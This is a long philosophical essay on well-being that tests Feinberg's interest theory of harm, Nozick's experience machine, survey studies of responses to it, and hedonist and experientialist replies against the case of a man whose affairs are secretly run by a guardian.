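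On Feinberg's account, Ben has an ulterior interest only in something he wants and can influence by his own efforts. But the guardian overrides all his orders, so he has no influence over the shops. If we read this condition literally, Ben has no interest in running the shops, and the guardian has nothing to set back. A guardian who overrode half of Ben's orders would then harm him, while one who overrode them all would not. Feinberg surely didn't mean this. The condition is there to exclude things like a fan's hopes for his team, whereas Ben's shops are beyond his influence only because the guardian interferes. We should ask what Ben could have influenced without that interference.

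The guardian might point out in his defense that he is a better businessman than Ben and has made him richer. Feinberg judges how serious a harm is by its effect on all of a person's interests together. Henberg praises him for seeing that interests are connected, so that a setback to one usually damages many others and occasionally advances one. Losing all one's money, for example, makes most of one's goals harder to reach but may help someone who wants to become more persevering. The guardian could say that Ben has gained in money what he lost in control. Whether the money makes up for the lost control depends on how much Ben cared about each, not on how pleased he is with his bank statements. The guardian may be right if Ben mainly wanted to be rich, but the extra money is poor compensation if Ben had turned down better-paid work to be his own boss.

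### Setbacks that are also wrongs

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg asks what conduct the state may make criminal. He defends a version of Mill's harm principle, which says that the need to prevent harm to other people is always a good reason for a criminal law. Defining harm as any setback to someone's interests would be too broad for this purpose. A shopkeeper who opens a better shop across the road may badly set back his rival's interests, but the state shouldn't punish him for it.

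In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) says that "harm" can mean a setback to a person's interests or a wrong, meaning a violation of his rights. For the harm principle, he counts something as a harm only if it is both. A setback to which the person consented doesn't count, because it doesn't violate his rights. Feinberg also recognises rare wrongs that set back no interest, and these don't count either.

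This restricts what the law should prevent, but it doesn't change what makes a life go worse. If accidents, rather than the guardian, disrupted Ben's affairs, they wouldn't harm him in the harm principle's sense, but it would be strange to conclude that he was better off. The broader sense is the one that matters for comparing his life with Alan's.

But the restriction may explain some of our reactions to Feinberg's examples. In all three, somebody behaves badly as well as setting back an interest, so we can easily mistake indignation at the culprit for a judgement about the victim's well-being. Indignation seems to explain most of our reaction to the trespasser. If the wind blew a stranger's hat over the wall and out again, it would interrupt the owner's exclusive possession for about as long, but hardly anybody would say that his life had gone worse. Our reaction to the libel depends less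 on there being a culprit. If an honest printing error attached the politician's name to a swindler's photograph, people in the remote county would still despise him, and he might still regard this as a misfortune.

### Harm after death

Feinberg also applies the theory to people who have died. He describes a man who spends thirty years building an institution, partly for the good it does and partly for his own glory. A month before the man's death, it collapses and he is publicly disgraced, but his friends hide this from him and he dies contented. Feinberg expects few people to deny that this gravely harms the founder. He then supposes that the collapse comes after the man's death. It damages the same interests to the same extent, and again the founder never hears about it. Feinberg sees no relevant difference, except that in the second story there may seem to be nobody left to harm.

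In 1977 Feinberg addressed the problem of the missing victim by suggesting that, strictly speaking, we harm interests. When Cain punches Abel on the nose, he directly harms Abel's interest in having an intact nose, and he harms Abel himself only in the sense that the interest is Abel's. Some interests, such as those in one's reputation or one's children's welfare, can outlive their owner, much as a person's debts can pass to his estate. A liar can therefore harm the founder's interest in his good name after the founder's death.

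Ernest Partridge attacked this idea in 1981. According to *The interests of the dead* (2006), he argued that an interest must belong to someone, and that after a death that person no longer exists. He also argued that nothing that happens later can change any moment of a completed life. Partridge thinks we can't owe anything to the dead either, because we would then owe it to a person who doesn't exist. This seems right as an objection to interests that exist independently of people, since it would be odd to worry about Abel's interest in an intact nose if Abel had never existed.

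By 1984 Feinberg had given a different answer, that the victim is the living person who had the interest. Waluchow (1986), in *Feinberg's Theory of “Preposthumous” Harm*, notes that this view draws heavily on a paper by George Pitcher. Hauskeller (2017) introduces the idea with a writer who spends his life on a philosophical masterpiece, which is lost soon after his death, before anyone has read it. If the loss harms anyone, it harms the writer as he was when alive, and he clearly existed then.

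Feinberg holds that a fire in 1990 can harm a man who died in 1980 without causing anything to happen in the past. Later events like the fire give us a reason to revise our estimate of how well a person's life went. Similarly, it was true in 1914 that the war then beginning was the first of two world wars, although nobody could have known this at the time and the second war had no effect on the fighting in the first.

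Waluchow calls the result "preposthumous" harm because it seems to place the harm before the event responsible for it. He doubts that Feinberg could explain why this happens only with events after death. If the writer was already suffering a harm in 1980 because of a fire ten years later, a woman who will break her leg next winter should already be suffering from the fall. Perhaps Feinberg could answer, as Nagel does about misfortunes in general, that the writer's misfortune doesn't need a date. The woman's pain has a date, but the failure of a life's work may be more like the fact about the first of two wars.

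Ben is alive while the guardian acts, so his case doesn't raise this problem. Feinberg could be right about Ben even if he is wrong about the dead. But Feinberg's opponents can also use his comparison of the two stories about the founder. Someone who is certain that nothing can harm the dead, and who agrees that the stories don't differ in any relevant way, will conclude that the founder wasn't harmed in either.

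Whether she should conclude this depends on why she thinks the dead are beyond harm. If her reason is that they don't exist, she has found a relevant difference, since the founder did exist when his institution collapsed a month before his death. If her reason is that the dead can't feel anything, it applies to the contented founder too. Her objection then relies on the experience requirement rather than on death, and she would need to defend that requirement against the same examples of betrayal and libel among the living.

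Feinberg's conclusion still has defenders. Luper argues that some events after people's deaths are good or bad for them, and that the dead therefore have moral standing. *Posthumous harm and changing desires* describes a widely used defence, which holds that an event after a person's death harms him by frustrating a desire he had while alive. Feinberg's view is similar, but he would first ask whether the desire was deep and stable enough to give the person a stake in the outcome.

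Kultgen objects that if each posthumous setback makes a life go slightly worse, enough small ones could turn an excellent life into one that wasn't worth living. A woman might love her work and her family and die happy at ninety, after which thousands of small things she had cared about go wrong. It is hard to believe that she might therefore have been better off never living. Kultgen calls this consequence "Posthumous Repugnancy" and thinks that we should give up the idea of posthumous harm to avoid it.

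Feinberg can reduce the number of harms, because idle and passing wishes don't create interests and few people have thousands of deep ones. But the objection would also apply if the woman were alive, since the same small things could have gone wrong without her knowledge and would add up to the same result. Anyone who believes in unexperienced harm therefore needs some limit on how much such harms can outweigh a life that the person enjoyed. One possible limit is that trivial setbacks, however many, never add up to a serious one. That limit wouldn't cover Ben's losses, since they include the main project of his working life.

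### Someone who never wanted to run his own life

Feinberg's account makes ulterior interests depend on wants, so a person without the relevant want has no such interest to set back. Feinberg accepts this consequence when he discusses moral character. The Stoic Epictetus thought a wicked man was already punished enough by being wicked. Feinberg thinks this is true only of a person who has a stake in being good. He can therefore call a contented villain well off. Becoming kind is in the villain's interest only if he wishes to be different.

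Most of us wouldn't change places with such a man. Feinberg's explanation is that we already want to be decent people, so we would lose something by the exchange. The man has no such want and loses nothing by staying as he is. On this account, our reluctance doesn't show that his character is bad for him, and corrupting someone harms him only if he had an interest in being good before the corruption began.

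Feinberg applies this to children as well. Moral education aims to give a child new wants, so that he comes to have a stake in being good, and not just to serve the interests he already has. Neglecting it does not directly harm a child whose character is unformed, provided he will still be able to pursue his own interests effectively, but it may harm his parents if they care about how he turns out.

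Now suppose the guardian also has a niece, Clara, who grows up in his house, likes her garden and her friends, and never wants to run her own life. The guardian decides where she lives and what work she does. It has never occurred to her that she could decide these things herself, and she wouldn't mind if somebody explained the arrangement. Ben had an interest in running his own affairs, and the guardian thwarted it. Clara seems to have no such interest, so if we treat control over one's life as Feinberg treats virtue, the guardian doesn't harm her by taking that control.

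It matters how Clara came to lack ambition. If she had been ambitious at twenty and the guardian had slowly talked her out of it, he would have set back an existing interest before it disappeared, and her later contentment wouldn't undo that. But if he started early enough, she never had an ambition for him to destroy. Feinberg's proviso about the child might help here, since it is doubtful whether Clara can pursue her interests effectively. Her garden flourishes and her friends visit, but she doesn't arrange either. Feinberg doesn't say whether effective pursuit means getting what one wants or being able to get it by one's own efforts. Clara meets only the first standard, so if he means the second, the guardian's way of raising her may have harmed her after all.

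Welfare interests look more promising, because people can have them without wanting the thing in question. The drinker has an interest in his liver whatever he thinks about it, and perhaps Clara has the same kind of interest in liberty. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg (1978) compares the options a law opens with those it closes, considering both their number and their fecundity, which is their tendency to lead to further options. Curfews and bans on selling alcohol to minors do badly on this test, so he thinks only some other interest can justify them. The guardian would do far worse, because he has closed nearly every important option Clara would otherwise have had, including those that lead to others, such as choosing a trade.

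But welfare interests matter, on Feinberg's account, because they are indispensable means to a person's other goals. He says that even the interest in staying alive has no value apart from the interests it serves. If liberty is valuable in the same way, it is hard to say what Clara loses by lacking it when the guardian brings about everything she wants. One answer is that her wants might change. At fifty she might want to open a restaurant, and then she would need the options he has closed. This is a good reason to want liberty for any real person, since nobody can foresee what she will want in thirty years. But it doesn't explain what Clara loses if we stipulate, as the example allows, that she dies at ninety without ever having wanted anything else.

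Feinberg claims that any interference with a voluntary action harms the person to some extent, and this covers part of Clara's life. If she writes to a friend and the guardian secretly sends something else, he has interfered with her action, even if she wouldn't have minded. But if she asks him to write for her, he hasn't interfered with anything. The more she has learned to leave to him, the fewer of her actions he can interfere with, and the less he harms her by this measure.

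Feinberg sees that the harm from a particular interference may be too trivial to support a strong claim against it. He suggests that a liberal may then have to argue instead that infringing a person's autonomy is seriously wrong even when it does him little harm. He later developed this into a right of personal sovereignty. In a passage from *Harm to Self*, quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he says that a person's life belongs to him alone, so he must be the one to decide what to do with it, "for better or worse". The last phrase shows that Feinberg isn't claiming that people do better when they decide for themselves. If Clara has this right, the guardian may have violated it without making her life any worse.

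## Nozick's experience machine and why people refuse it

Clara is a hard case for Feinberg because he thinks most of a person's interests depend on what she wants. Robert Nozick thought that some things matter in a life whether or not the person wants them, and that pleasant experience is only one of the things that matter. Most philosophers know his view through his thought experiment about the experience machine.

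Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next batch. In the tank, she believes everything is really happening. Nozick removes some practical reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside and look after them, and any distress she feels beforehand is trivial compared with a lifetime of bliss. He asks his readers whether they would plug in for life, and expects them to refuse.

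Nozick suggests three reasons for refusing. One is that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Often we want the experience only because we want to do the thing. Someone who longs to stand on a summit after a hard climb probably wouldn't care about the feeling if she didn't want to climb. He asks in a parenthesis why we want to do things rather than merely experience them, but he doesn't answer.

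Nozick also thinks that we want to be a certain sort of person. He holds that there is no answer to whether someone who has been in the tank for years is brave, kind or witty, and he calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". This seems too strong. A coward doesn't stop being a coward when he falls asleep, so it isn't clear why he should stop when he gets into a tank. But if every brave thing a person in the tank seems to do comes from the machine's library of experiences, he isn't being brave.

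The remaining reason is that the machine confines us to a man-made reality, whereas many of us want to stay open to something deeper. Nozick thinks this explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs. Some see the drugs as small experience machines and others see them as a way to reach a deeper reality, so the two sides may agree about what matters and disagree only about what the drugs do.

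### Machines that live our lives for us

Discussions of Nozick often stop at the experience machine, but he goes on to imagine others, each supplying something the earlier ones lacked. The transformation machine turns us into whatever sort of person we want to be, provided that we remain ourselves. A timid man could use it to become brave and then get into the experience machine. Nozick is sure that nobody would do this, and concludes that something matters to us besides our experiences and what we are like.

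Perhaps we also want to make a difference to the world. So Nozick imagines a result machine, which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced. If a woman would have founded a hospital, the machine founds it, and real patients recover there. The machine also adds her "vector input", meaning the size and direction of her contribution, to anything that people do together. If she would have been one of six people pushing a car out of a ditch, the machine pushes as hard as she would have, and in the same direction. People outside therefore have no grounds to complain that her absence makes the world worse.

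Nozick says that what disturbs him most about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that we may want to live our lives ourselves, in contact with reality.

It isn't obvious what this complaint means, because machines do many things for us without living our lives. A paralysed novelist whose device types whatever she decides to write is clearly writing her own novel. If a second device instead worked out what she would have written and printed the book before she had thought of a plot, the text might be the same, word for word, but she would have been unnecessary. Nozick's description fits the second device better, since the result machine produces what its user *would* produce, apparently without the user having to decide anything first.

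Nozick hints at an explanation when he says that the issue is connected with free will and with causal accounts of knowledge. On a causal account, a man knows that it is raining only if the rain causes his belief in the right way. If he believes it because a neighbour is hosing down the window, he doesn't know it, even if it is also raining. Something similar may be true of action, so that a person has done something only if it happened because she decided to do it.

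The result machine is the closest of Nozick's machines to the guardian example. Ben isn't in a tank. His shops sell real goods, and his friends read real letters. He also has a character, because he works hard and is kind or unkind to the people he meets, so Nozick's worry about becoming a blob doesn't apply to him. He is in touch with much of reality, although he is badly wrong about his own part in it. His main loss is that he wants to do certain things but only has the experience of doing them, while somebody else brings about the results.

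In one respect Ben is worse off than someone with a result machine. The machine produces what its user would have produced, so her character and aims still shape what happens. The guardian swaps Ben's ballot for one the guardian chose, and would have cast the same vote if Ben had supported another party. A guardian who always did what Ben would have done would be taking less from him. One who waited for Ben's orders and carried them out would only be acting as his clerk, though he would still be wrong to open Ben's post.

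### The deceptions of 1989

Nozick revised the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). Users can now program the rest of their lives at once, and they forget having done so. A random device can keep some of their experiences uncertain. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. Nozick has no objection to short visits. He asks whether plugging in would be the very best life, or at least tied for best, as it should be if only how a life feels from the inside matters. He is not asking whether it would be better than a life of torture. He advises readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their minds because of a theory.

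Nozick also gives an example without a machine. We wouldn't wish our children a life full of satisfactions that all depended on deceptions they would never detect. Critics and friends praise the child's art but snigger behind her back. Her husband seems faithful but has secret affairs, and her own children pretend to love her but detest her. Nozick doubts that many people would call this a wonderful life because it feels so pleasant from the inside.

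The daughter resembles Nagel's betrayed man, but Nozick asks what a parent would wish for her, which is a better question than what people would choose for themselves. A person choosing for himself may give up some of his own good for a cause. A parent who imagines her daughter's future mostly wants it to go well for the daughter. But parents also want their children to be honest, and they are angry with anyone who mocks them, so some of their reaction is about the mockers. We can remove the mockers by supposing that a gallery has mixed up its labels and everyone sincerely admires the daughter for pictures that someone else painted. Many parents would still want something better for her, though perhaps less strongly.

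Like Feinberg, Nozick thinks that the deceived daughter wants to be loved, not just to enjoy believing that she is. But he also thinks that a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He therefore denies that the machine is bad simply because it fails to give us what we desire.

The connection to reality that Nozick has in mind includes exploring it, responding to it and altering it. Clara sees her garden as it is and knows who her friends are, so she does plenty of exploring and responding. She does much less altering, because the guardian arranges nearly everything. On Nozick's view she is missing something valuable even though she has never wanted it. A sceptic will ask why anyone should believe this, and Nozick mostly relies on our agreeing with him about the examples.

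He also says that a person in the machine would make no choices, and that we want our choices to be real. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, replies that the machine could offer its user better apparent options and let her choose among them, instead of playing her a fixed recording. Her choices would then be real, but the things she thought she was choosing wouldn't happen. Ben is in a similar situation with his letters and his vote. So if Ben lacks something that Alan has, it is choices that take effect rather than the act of choosing.

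Nozick also considers a variation in which everyone floats in the same tank and the machine gives them matching parts of a single illusion. He finds this less objectionable, because part of what distressed him about the original was that each person was alone in it. But he still objects, since people want to share a world and want that world to be real.

### From refusing the machine to being worse off

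Philosophers have often treated the experience machine as a quick refutation of hedonism. A common version of the argument goes like this:

1. Most people would refuse to plug in for life, although life in the machine would be more pleasant.
2. So things other than their experiences matter to them.
3. So things other than their experiences make their lives go better or worse for them.
4. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person who lives it.
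5. So hedonism is false.

The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3. Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) traces it to the word "matters". Saying that something matters to a person can mean that he cares about it or that his well-being depends on it. A farmer's daughter who has moved to the city may care whether it rains on the old fields, but it takes a further argument to show that her own life goes better when it does. The refusals show that people care about more than experience. Hedonists can agree, since their theory is about what benefits people, not what they care about.

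Kawall (1999), in *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, illustrates the gap with an example. Suppose someone offers you a very happy and productive life, in which you would also make other people happier, on condition that you leave your home, family and friends and never see them again. Most people would refuse. Everything in the new life is real, so a preference for reality can't explain their refusal. Kawall thinks people would reject almost any life that required them to abandon their commitments.

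Kawall adds that what we value can compete with our own well-being. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades gets what he most wants, but we admire him because he has given up his own good for theirs. If getting what one values always made one's life go better, his sacrifice would be merely prudent. Kawall suggests that someone who refuses the machine may likewise be giving up some well-being for something else.

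This is a good reply to the five-step argument, but the comparison with the soldier isn't perfect. The soldier acts for his comrades, while Nozick's reader has no one to save, because everyone else can plug in too. If she refuses because she wants to write a novel herself, it sounds odd to say that she is sacrificing herself for the novel. Kawall can answer that people also give things up for impersonal ends, like scientists who devote themselves to finding the truth. Still, many of the things people want to do outside the machine are things they want for their own lives.

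One way to close the gap is to add a premise that connects what people want with what is good for them, and Silverstein tries several. The simplest is that well-being consists of getting what we want, but he points out that many critics of hedonism reject this too, because people often get what they want and are no better off. A weaker premise is that if nearly everyone wants something for its own sake, it is probably good for them. Silverstein objects by imagining that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everyone crave them. People smoke constantly, enjoy none of it, and turn down a cure. They want to smoke for its own sake, but it is hard to believe that smoking is good for them. The example shows that a nearly universal want can be worthless. But we may not learn much about the machine from it, because the smokers can't explain their craving, whereas people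 who refuse to plug in can usually give reasons and stand by them after thinking it over.

Silverstein also helps hedonists explain why nearly everyone is reluctant to plug in. We learn to want the things that have made us happy, and in time we want them for themselves. Deception nearly always ends badly, so we become strongly attached to reality. People who pursue only their own happiness tend not to find it, which Henry Sidgwick called the paradox of hedonism, so we also learn not to aim at happiness too directly. Both habits serve us well in ordinary life, but they mislead us about the machine because it is one of the few places where we could cut ourselves off from reality, aim straight at happiness, and get it.

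A hedonist might similarly explain the betrayed man's distress as a product of habit, but Silverstein goes further. He argues that because all our desires trace back to happiness, happiness is probably the only thing that is good for us in itself. That doesn't follow. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, points out that we may have our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and nobody would infer from this that reproductive success is the only thing worth having. Silverstein's account may weaken our confidence in our attachment to reality, but it gives us no special reason to trust our attachment to happiness.

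Bramble, himself a hedonist, thinks the whole dispute about choice misses Nozick's point. In his reading, imagining the choice just helps readers see that plugging in wouldn't be best for a person, and Nozick infers nothing from what people would choose. The argument then needs only two premises, that plugging in wouldn't be best for someone and that hedonism implies it would be. Because the first premise is already about well-being, the argument needs no step from choice to well-being. But the only support left for that premise is that most people find it obvious.

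It is doubtful that Nozick meant this in 1974. Bramble reports Fred Feldman's objection that the original passage never mentions well-being and is almost entirely about what matters to us. Nozick's stated conclusion there is that we can't claim that only animals' feelings limit what we may do to them until we know what matters for people besides their experiences, and know that it doesn't matter for animals too. The 1989 version is much easier to read in Bramble's way, because Nozick asks directly whether plugging in would be the best life.

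If the argument rests on a judgement that most people find obvious, hedonists have to explain why so many people are wrong, and Bramble doesn't think they have done this yet. Silverstein would have to explain how *wanting* contact with reality leads someone to judge that it is *good* for people in general, and which judgements about well-being we can still trust if our desires have distorted this one. Bramble also says he finds it obvious that plugging in wouldn't be best for a person, although he doubts that he desires contact with reality for its own sake.

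Bramble thinks the machine is also a problem for desire theories. These theories imply that plugging in is best for anyone who wants that above all else, and he says that we tend to think such a person is making a mistake. Perhaps that depends on the person. We might think it of a healthy student who is slightly bored, but we would be slower to say it to someone who has been in severe pain for ten years.

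### Lin's two lives

Lin agrees that the machine doesn't refute hedonism, but thinks it still gives us some reason to reject it. He suggests comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from beginning to end, instead of asking what people would choose or what they care about. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) summarise the argument in *Freebie Problem*. A lives in the real world, while B has the same experiences inside a machine, and nobody cares about B or depends on him. The argument is that A has more well-being than B, which would not be the case if hedonism were true, so hedonism is false.

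Nobody in this story has to leave home or trust an unfamiliar technology, so fear and homesickness can't explain the verdict. We also don't have to infer what is good for people from what they want. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman and the comparison between Alan and Ben have the same structure.

But the repair creates a problem. In the original story, people turn down a great deal of pleasure to stay in the real world, which suggests that they value it highly, whereas in Lin's version they give up nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* calls this the freebie problem. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true, and if there is even a small chance that contact with reality is good for us, it makes sense to pick A's life when we lose no pleasure by doing so, just as one might accept a free lottery ticket without expecting to win. The objection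 is strong against anyone who asks people to *choose* between the two lives, but weaker against Lin, who asks which life is better. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism might well choose A's life to be on the safe side, but should still say that the two lives are probably equally good.

Bramble has a different worry. He finds the claim that two lives that feel the same are equally good much more plausible than the claim that plugging in would be best for somebody halfway through an ordinary life. If many people share his reaction, Lin has removed not only the distractions but also some of what made Nozick's example persuasive.

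Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that we may prefer the real life on moral grounds, because A contributes something to the world and B doesn't. Nozick's result machine suggests a reply. If B has one of those as well, his discoveries cure real patients and his novels reach real readers, so the world gets as much from his life as from A's. B's position is then very like Ben's, except that Ben can walk around his own shops. If A's life still seems better for A, the reason can't be that he has done more good for others.

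### What the surveys found

Nozick guessed that his readers would refuse the machine. Since 2010 several philosophers have asked people whether they would, and the answers depend heavily on the details of the story.

The first challenge reversed the thought experiment. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, de Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man apologises for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people simply preferred reality, most should say yes.

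The answers depended on what students were told about their real lives. When they were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the remaining 13 per cent as the result for the reversed machine in general, but that figure comes from this version alone and represents 3 of 24 students. The preference is also easy to explain, since even someone who values reality highly may not value it enough to go to prison for it. More surprisingly, only half of the students wanted to return to reality when their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

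De Brigard explained his results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes some of the evidence for this bias. In one experiment, researchers rewarded students for filling in a survey by giving them either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. Only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap, although chance should have left many with the item they liked less. De Brigard concluded that the refusal to plug in is not evidence that people value contact with reality.

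However, preferring one's present life isn't always a bias. People who leave the reversed machine lose everyone they know, or think they know, and it isn't irrational to mind that. Smith objected that the samples were small and that the reversed stories treat relationships differently from Nozick's original. His own experiments suggested that this difference may exaggerate the bias, though he got a similar result when he gave a neutral version to a more varied group in two countries. In that group, 71 per cent preferred to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent of De Brigard's students in a similar version.

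In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested Nozick's own story, which De Brigard hadn't done. Of the 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students surveyed in 2012, 66 (about 84 per cent) refused to plug in. Many gave reasons that Nozick had tried to rule out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said that they had responsibilities, or that coming out every two years would be depressing. Weijers also discounted answers that called the machine scary or unnatural. As the encyclopedia points out, this seems unfair, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's reasons for refusing it.

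Weijers then wrote a story to avoid these problems. A stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers told the students to assume that the machine always works and to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society. He asked what would be "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", which is much closer to a question about well-being than "Would you plug in?" Of the 77 students, 42 (54.5 per cent) chose the machine.

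Status quo bias cannot be credited with the whole change, from 16 per cent to 54.5 per cent, because the Boris story differs from Nozick's in several ways at once. In an earlier round, Weijers had compared two stories about Boris, only one of which divided his past equally between the machine and reality. The equal division raised the share choosing the machine by about 12 percentage points, from about 48 per cent (45 of 93) to about 60 per cent (75 of 124). Deciding for a stranger probably reduces the bias too, since one's own life is no longer at stake, but it also removes any personal reason for loyalty to that life.

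In that earlier round, Weijers told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while in the later one he said only that it felt as if they did. The share choosing the machine for Boris was about six percentage points lower in the later round. The difference is too small to support any conclusion, and the two rounds surveyed different students, but this comparison is the closest these surveys come to testing whether people care about control itself.

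Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris would be far happier in the machine, so someone could think reality is good for people and still advise him to plug in because so much pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. He put it to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. This time 73 (90 per cent) said Boris should choose the real life. Of the 8 who chose the machine, 7 either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

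The form had no box for saying that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. Rowland replies that respondents also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Rowland adds that people who thought the lives equal should have split roughly evenly between the boxes. This is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't deal with the freebie problem. A respondent who thought the lives probably equal would still have had a reason to tick "real life", in case it was better. People also tend to look for reasons that support an answer they have just given.

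Other changes to the story also make a large difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hindriks and Douven (2018) found 71 per cent refusing a short version of Nozick's machine. When they replaced the machine with a pill, the share who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. But the pill changes only how people feel and leaves them in the real world among real friends. The result may therefore show that many people don't mind unearned pleasure as long as they keep their connection to everything else, which is hardly an objection to Nozick. Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that provides constant bliss but no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent called it a good future that we should want to achieve. But a question about all sentient life invites moral answers, so the responses are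 weak evidence of what is good for any one person.

According to the encyclopedia, Löhr (2018) found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the story. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others misread the story or resisted some part of it. For example, one philosopher was asked to think only of his own good but answered that his girlfriend would be sad.

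*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard 2025) adds risk aversion to status quo bias as an explanation of why people refuse. Together they probably account for much of the resistance to Nozick's original offer, which asks people to exchange the only life they know for a tank. But status quo bias can't explain why half of the students in the Monaco case wanted to leave the machine, since for them the machine *was* the status quo. Nor does it easily explain why 45 per cent of Weijers's students recommended the less pleasant life to Boris, who had spent equal time in both. Those students may have been mistaken, but they weren't just favouring the status quo. Weijers concludes only that his story gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being.

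Ben's case raises a question about control that none of these stories isolates. When Boris enters the machine, he loses real friends and achievements, true beliefs, and control over his affairs, so a preference for the real life could be due to any of these losses. Testing what people think about control would require a case more like the result machine, where the friends and achievements stay in the world and only the person's own part in bringing things about disappears.

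Even a perfectly designed question might not produce a stable answer. Weijers mentions that he has sometimes asked people without philosophical training whether an event can make their lives go worse if they never experience any of its effects, directly or indirectly. He has also asked them whether an insult behind their backs can do so under the same condition. They answer both questions confidently but often contradict themselves.

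## The hedonist and experientialist replies

Hedonists accept that betrayal, libel and the experience machine trouble people, but consider these reactions less reliable than the simpler thought that nothing can make someone better or worse off unless it affects how his life feels. This thought is called the experience requirement. In *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, Hawkins (2016) traces the name to James Griffin, who introduced it in 1986 while discussing the move from theories about mental states to desire theories.

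### Stating the requirement

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Bramble says that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what her experiences are like. Eden Lin, who rejects this requirement, words it as the claim that two beings can't differ in well-being unless they differ in what their experiences are like.

The choice of wording matters for Ben. Bramble's wording requires comparing Ben's actual life with the one he would have had without the guardian, and those two lives would hardly have felt the same. He would have sent and received different letters, and some of his shops might have failed. So the guardian has affected Ben's experience, and a hedonist still has to ask whether he made it more or less pleasant. If the shops would have failed, he may have made it more pleasant. Lin's wording allows a direct comparison between Alan and Ben. Their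 lives feel the same, so neither man can be better off than the other.

The requirement also allows that people can be harmed by things they don't notice. Bramble borrows an example from Eric Schwitzgebel, whose wife remarks that he seems angry about having to wash up again. He searches his feelings and sincerely denies it, but she is right, because she can judge his mood better from his face than he can by introspection. Daniel Haybron adds that tense people often realise they are tense only when someone massages them. If people can feel bad without realising it, a hedonist will count those feelings as reducing their well-being. The stipulation that Alan's and Ben's lives feel the same must therefore cover unnoticed feelings. If Ben's friends' replies always struck him as slightly off and left him faintly uneasy for forty years, a hedonist could agree that he was worse off than Alan.

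### Hedonism and its rivals

Bramble thinks the requirement is the best reason to be a hedonist. His argument goes like this:

1. If things must affect a person's experiences to benefit or harm her, this is probably because benefiting and harming just consist in affecting experiences.
2. If benefiting and harming just consist in affecting experiences, they probably just consist in affecting pleasures and pains.
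3. So if the experience requirement is true, hedonism is probably true.

One might object to step 1 that a benefit could need two ingredients, such as pleasure and real fame. Bramble replies that this view violates the requirement. Suppose a singer has both, and then the public forgets her while she is living abroad. She doesn't hear about it and goes on enjoying the fame she thinks she still has. On the two-ingredient view, she has lost the benefit even though her experience hasn't changed.

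Bramble takes step 2 for granted, and van der Deijl (2018) objects to this in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*. Even if only experience matters, pleasure may not be the only thing in experience worth having. Hawkins repeats Griffin's example of Sigmund Freud, who in his last illness refused painkillers because they dulled his thinking. Freud gave up comfort for a different kind of experience, so his choice is a problem for hedonism but not for the experience requirement.

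On van der Deijl's own view, pleasure and pain remain central, but novelty, beauty, the experience of compassion and a sense of understanding oneself can also improve a life, as long as the person enjoys them. This pluralistic experientialism avoids an old complaint against hedonism. Critics called hedonism a philosophy fit for swine because it ranks a very simple life above a rich one if the simple life is slightly more pleasant.

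Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, uses an example from J. M. E. McTaggart to reach a similar view. An oyster-like creature feels no pain and only the faintest pleasure, but lives for thousands of years. If pleasure is all that counts, and every day's pleasure adds to the total, the creature will eventually have had a better life than any human. Kraut thinks that no amount of such pleasure could match a normal human lifetime filled with the best things we can experience. He holds that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, and that pleasure is only one element in a good experience.

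Kraut then defends the experience machine against Nozick. He grants that a three-year-old who uses it to taste chocolate cake all day, year after year, has chosen badly. But he blames the narrowness of her experience rather than the illusion, because she would be no better off eating real cake all day, even if it never made her ill. Kraut also argues that someone who uses the machine to hear Bach's sonatas for solo violin gains as much as they would from hearing a real violinist.

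The music example is persuasive, but people go to concerts for the experience. Someone who wants to run a business usually wants something to happen in the shops, and it is less clear that a perfect impression of it would be just as good.

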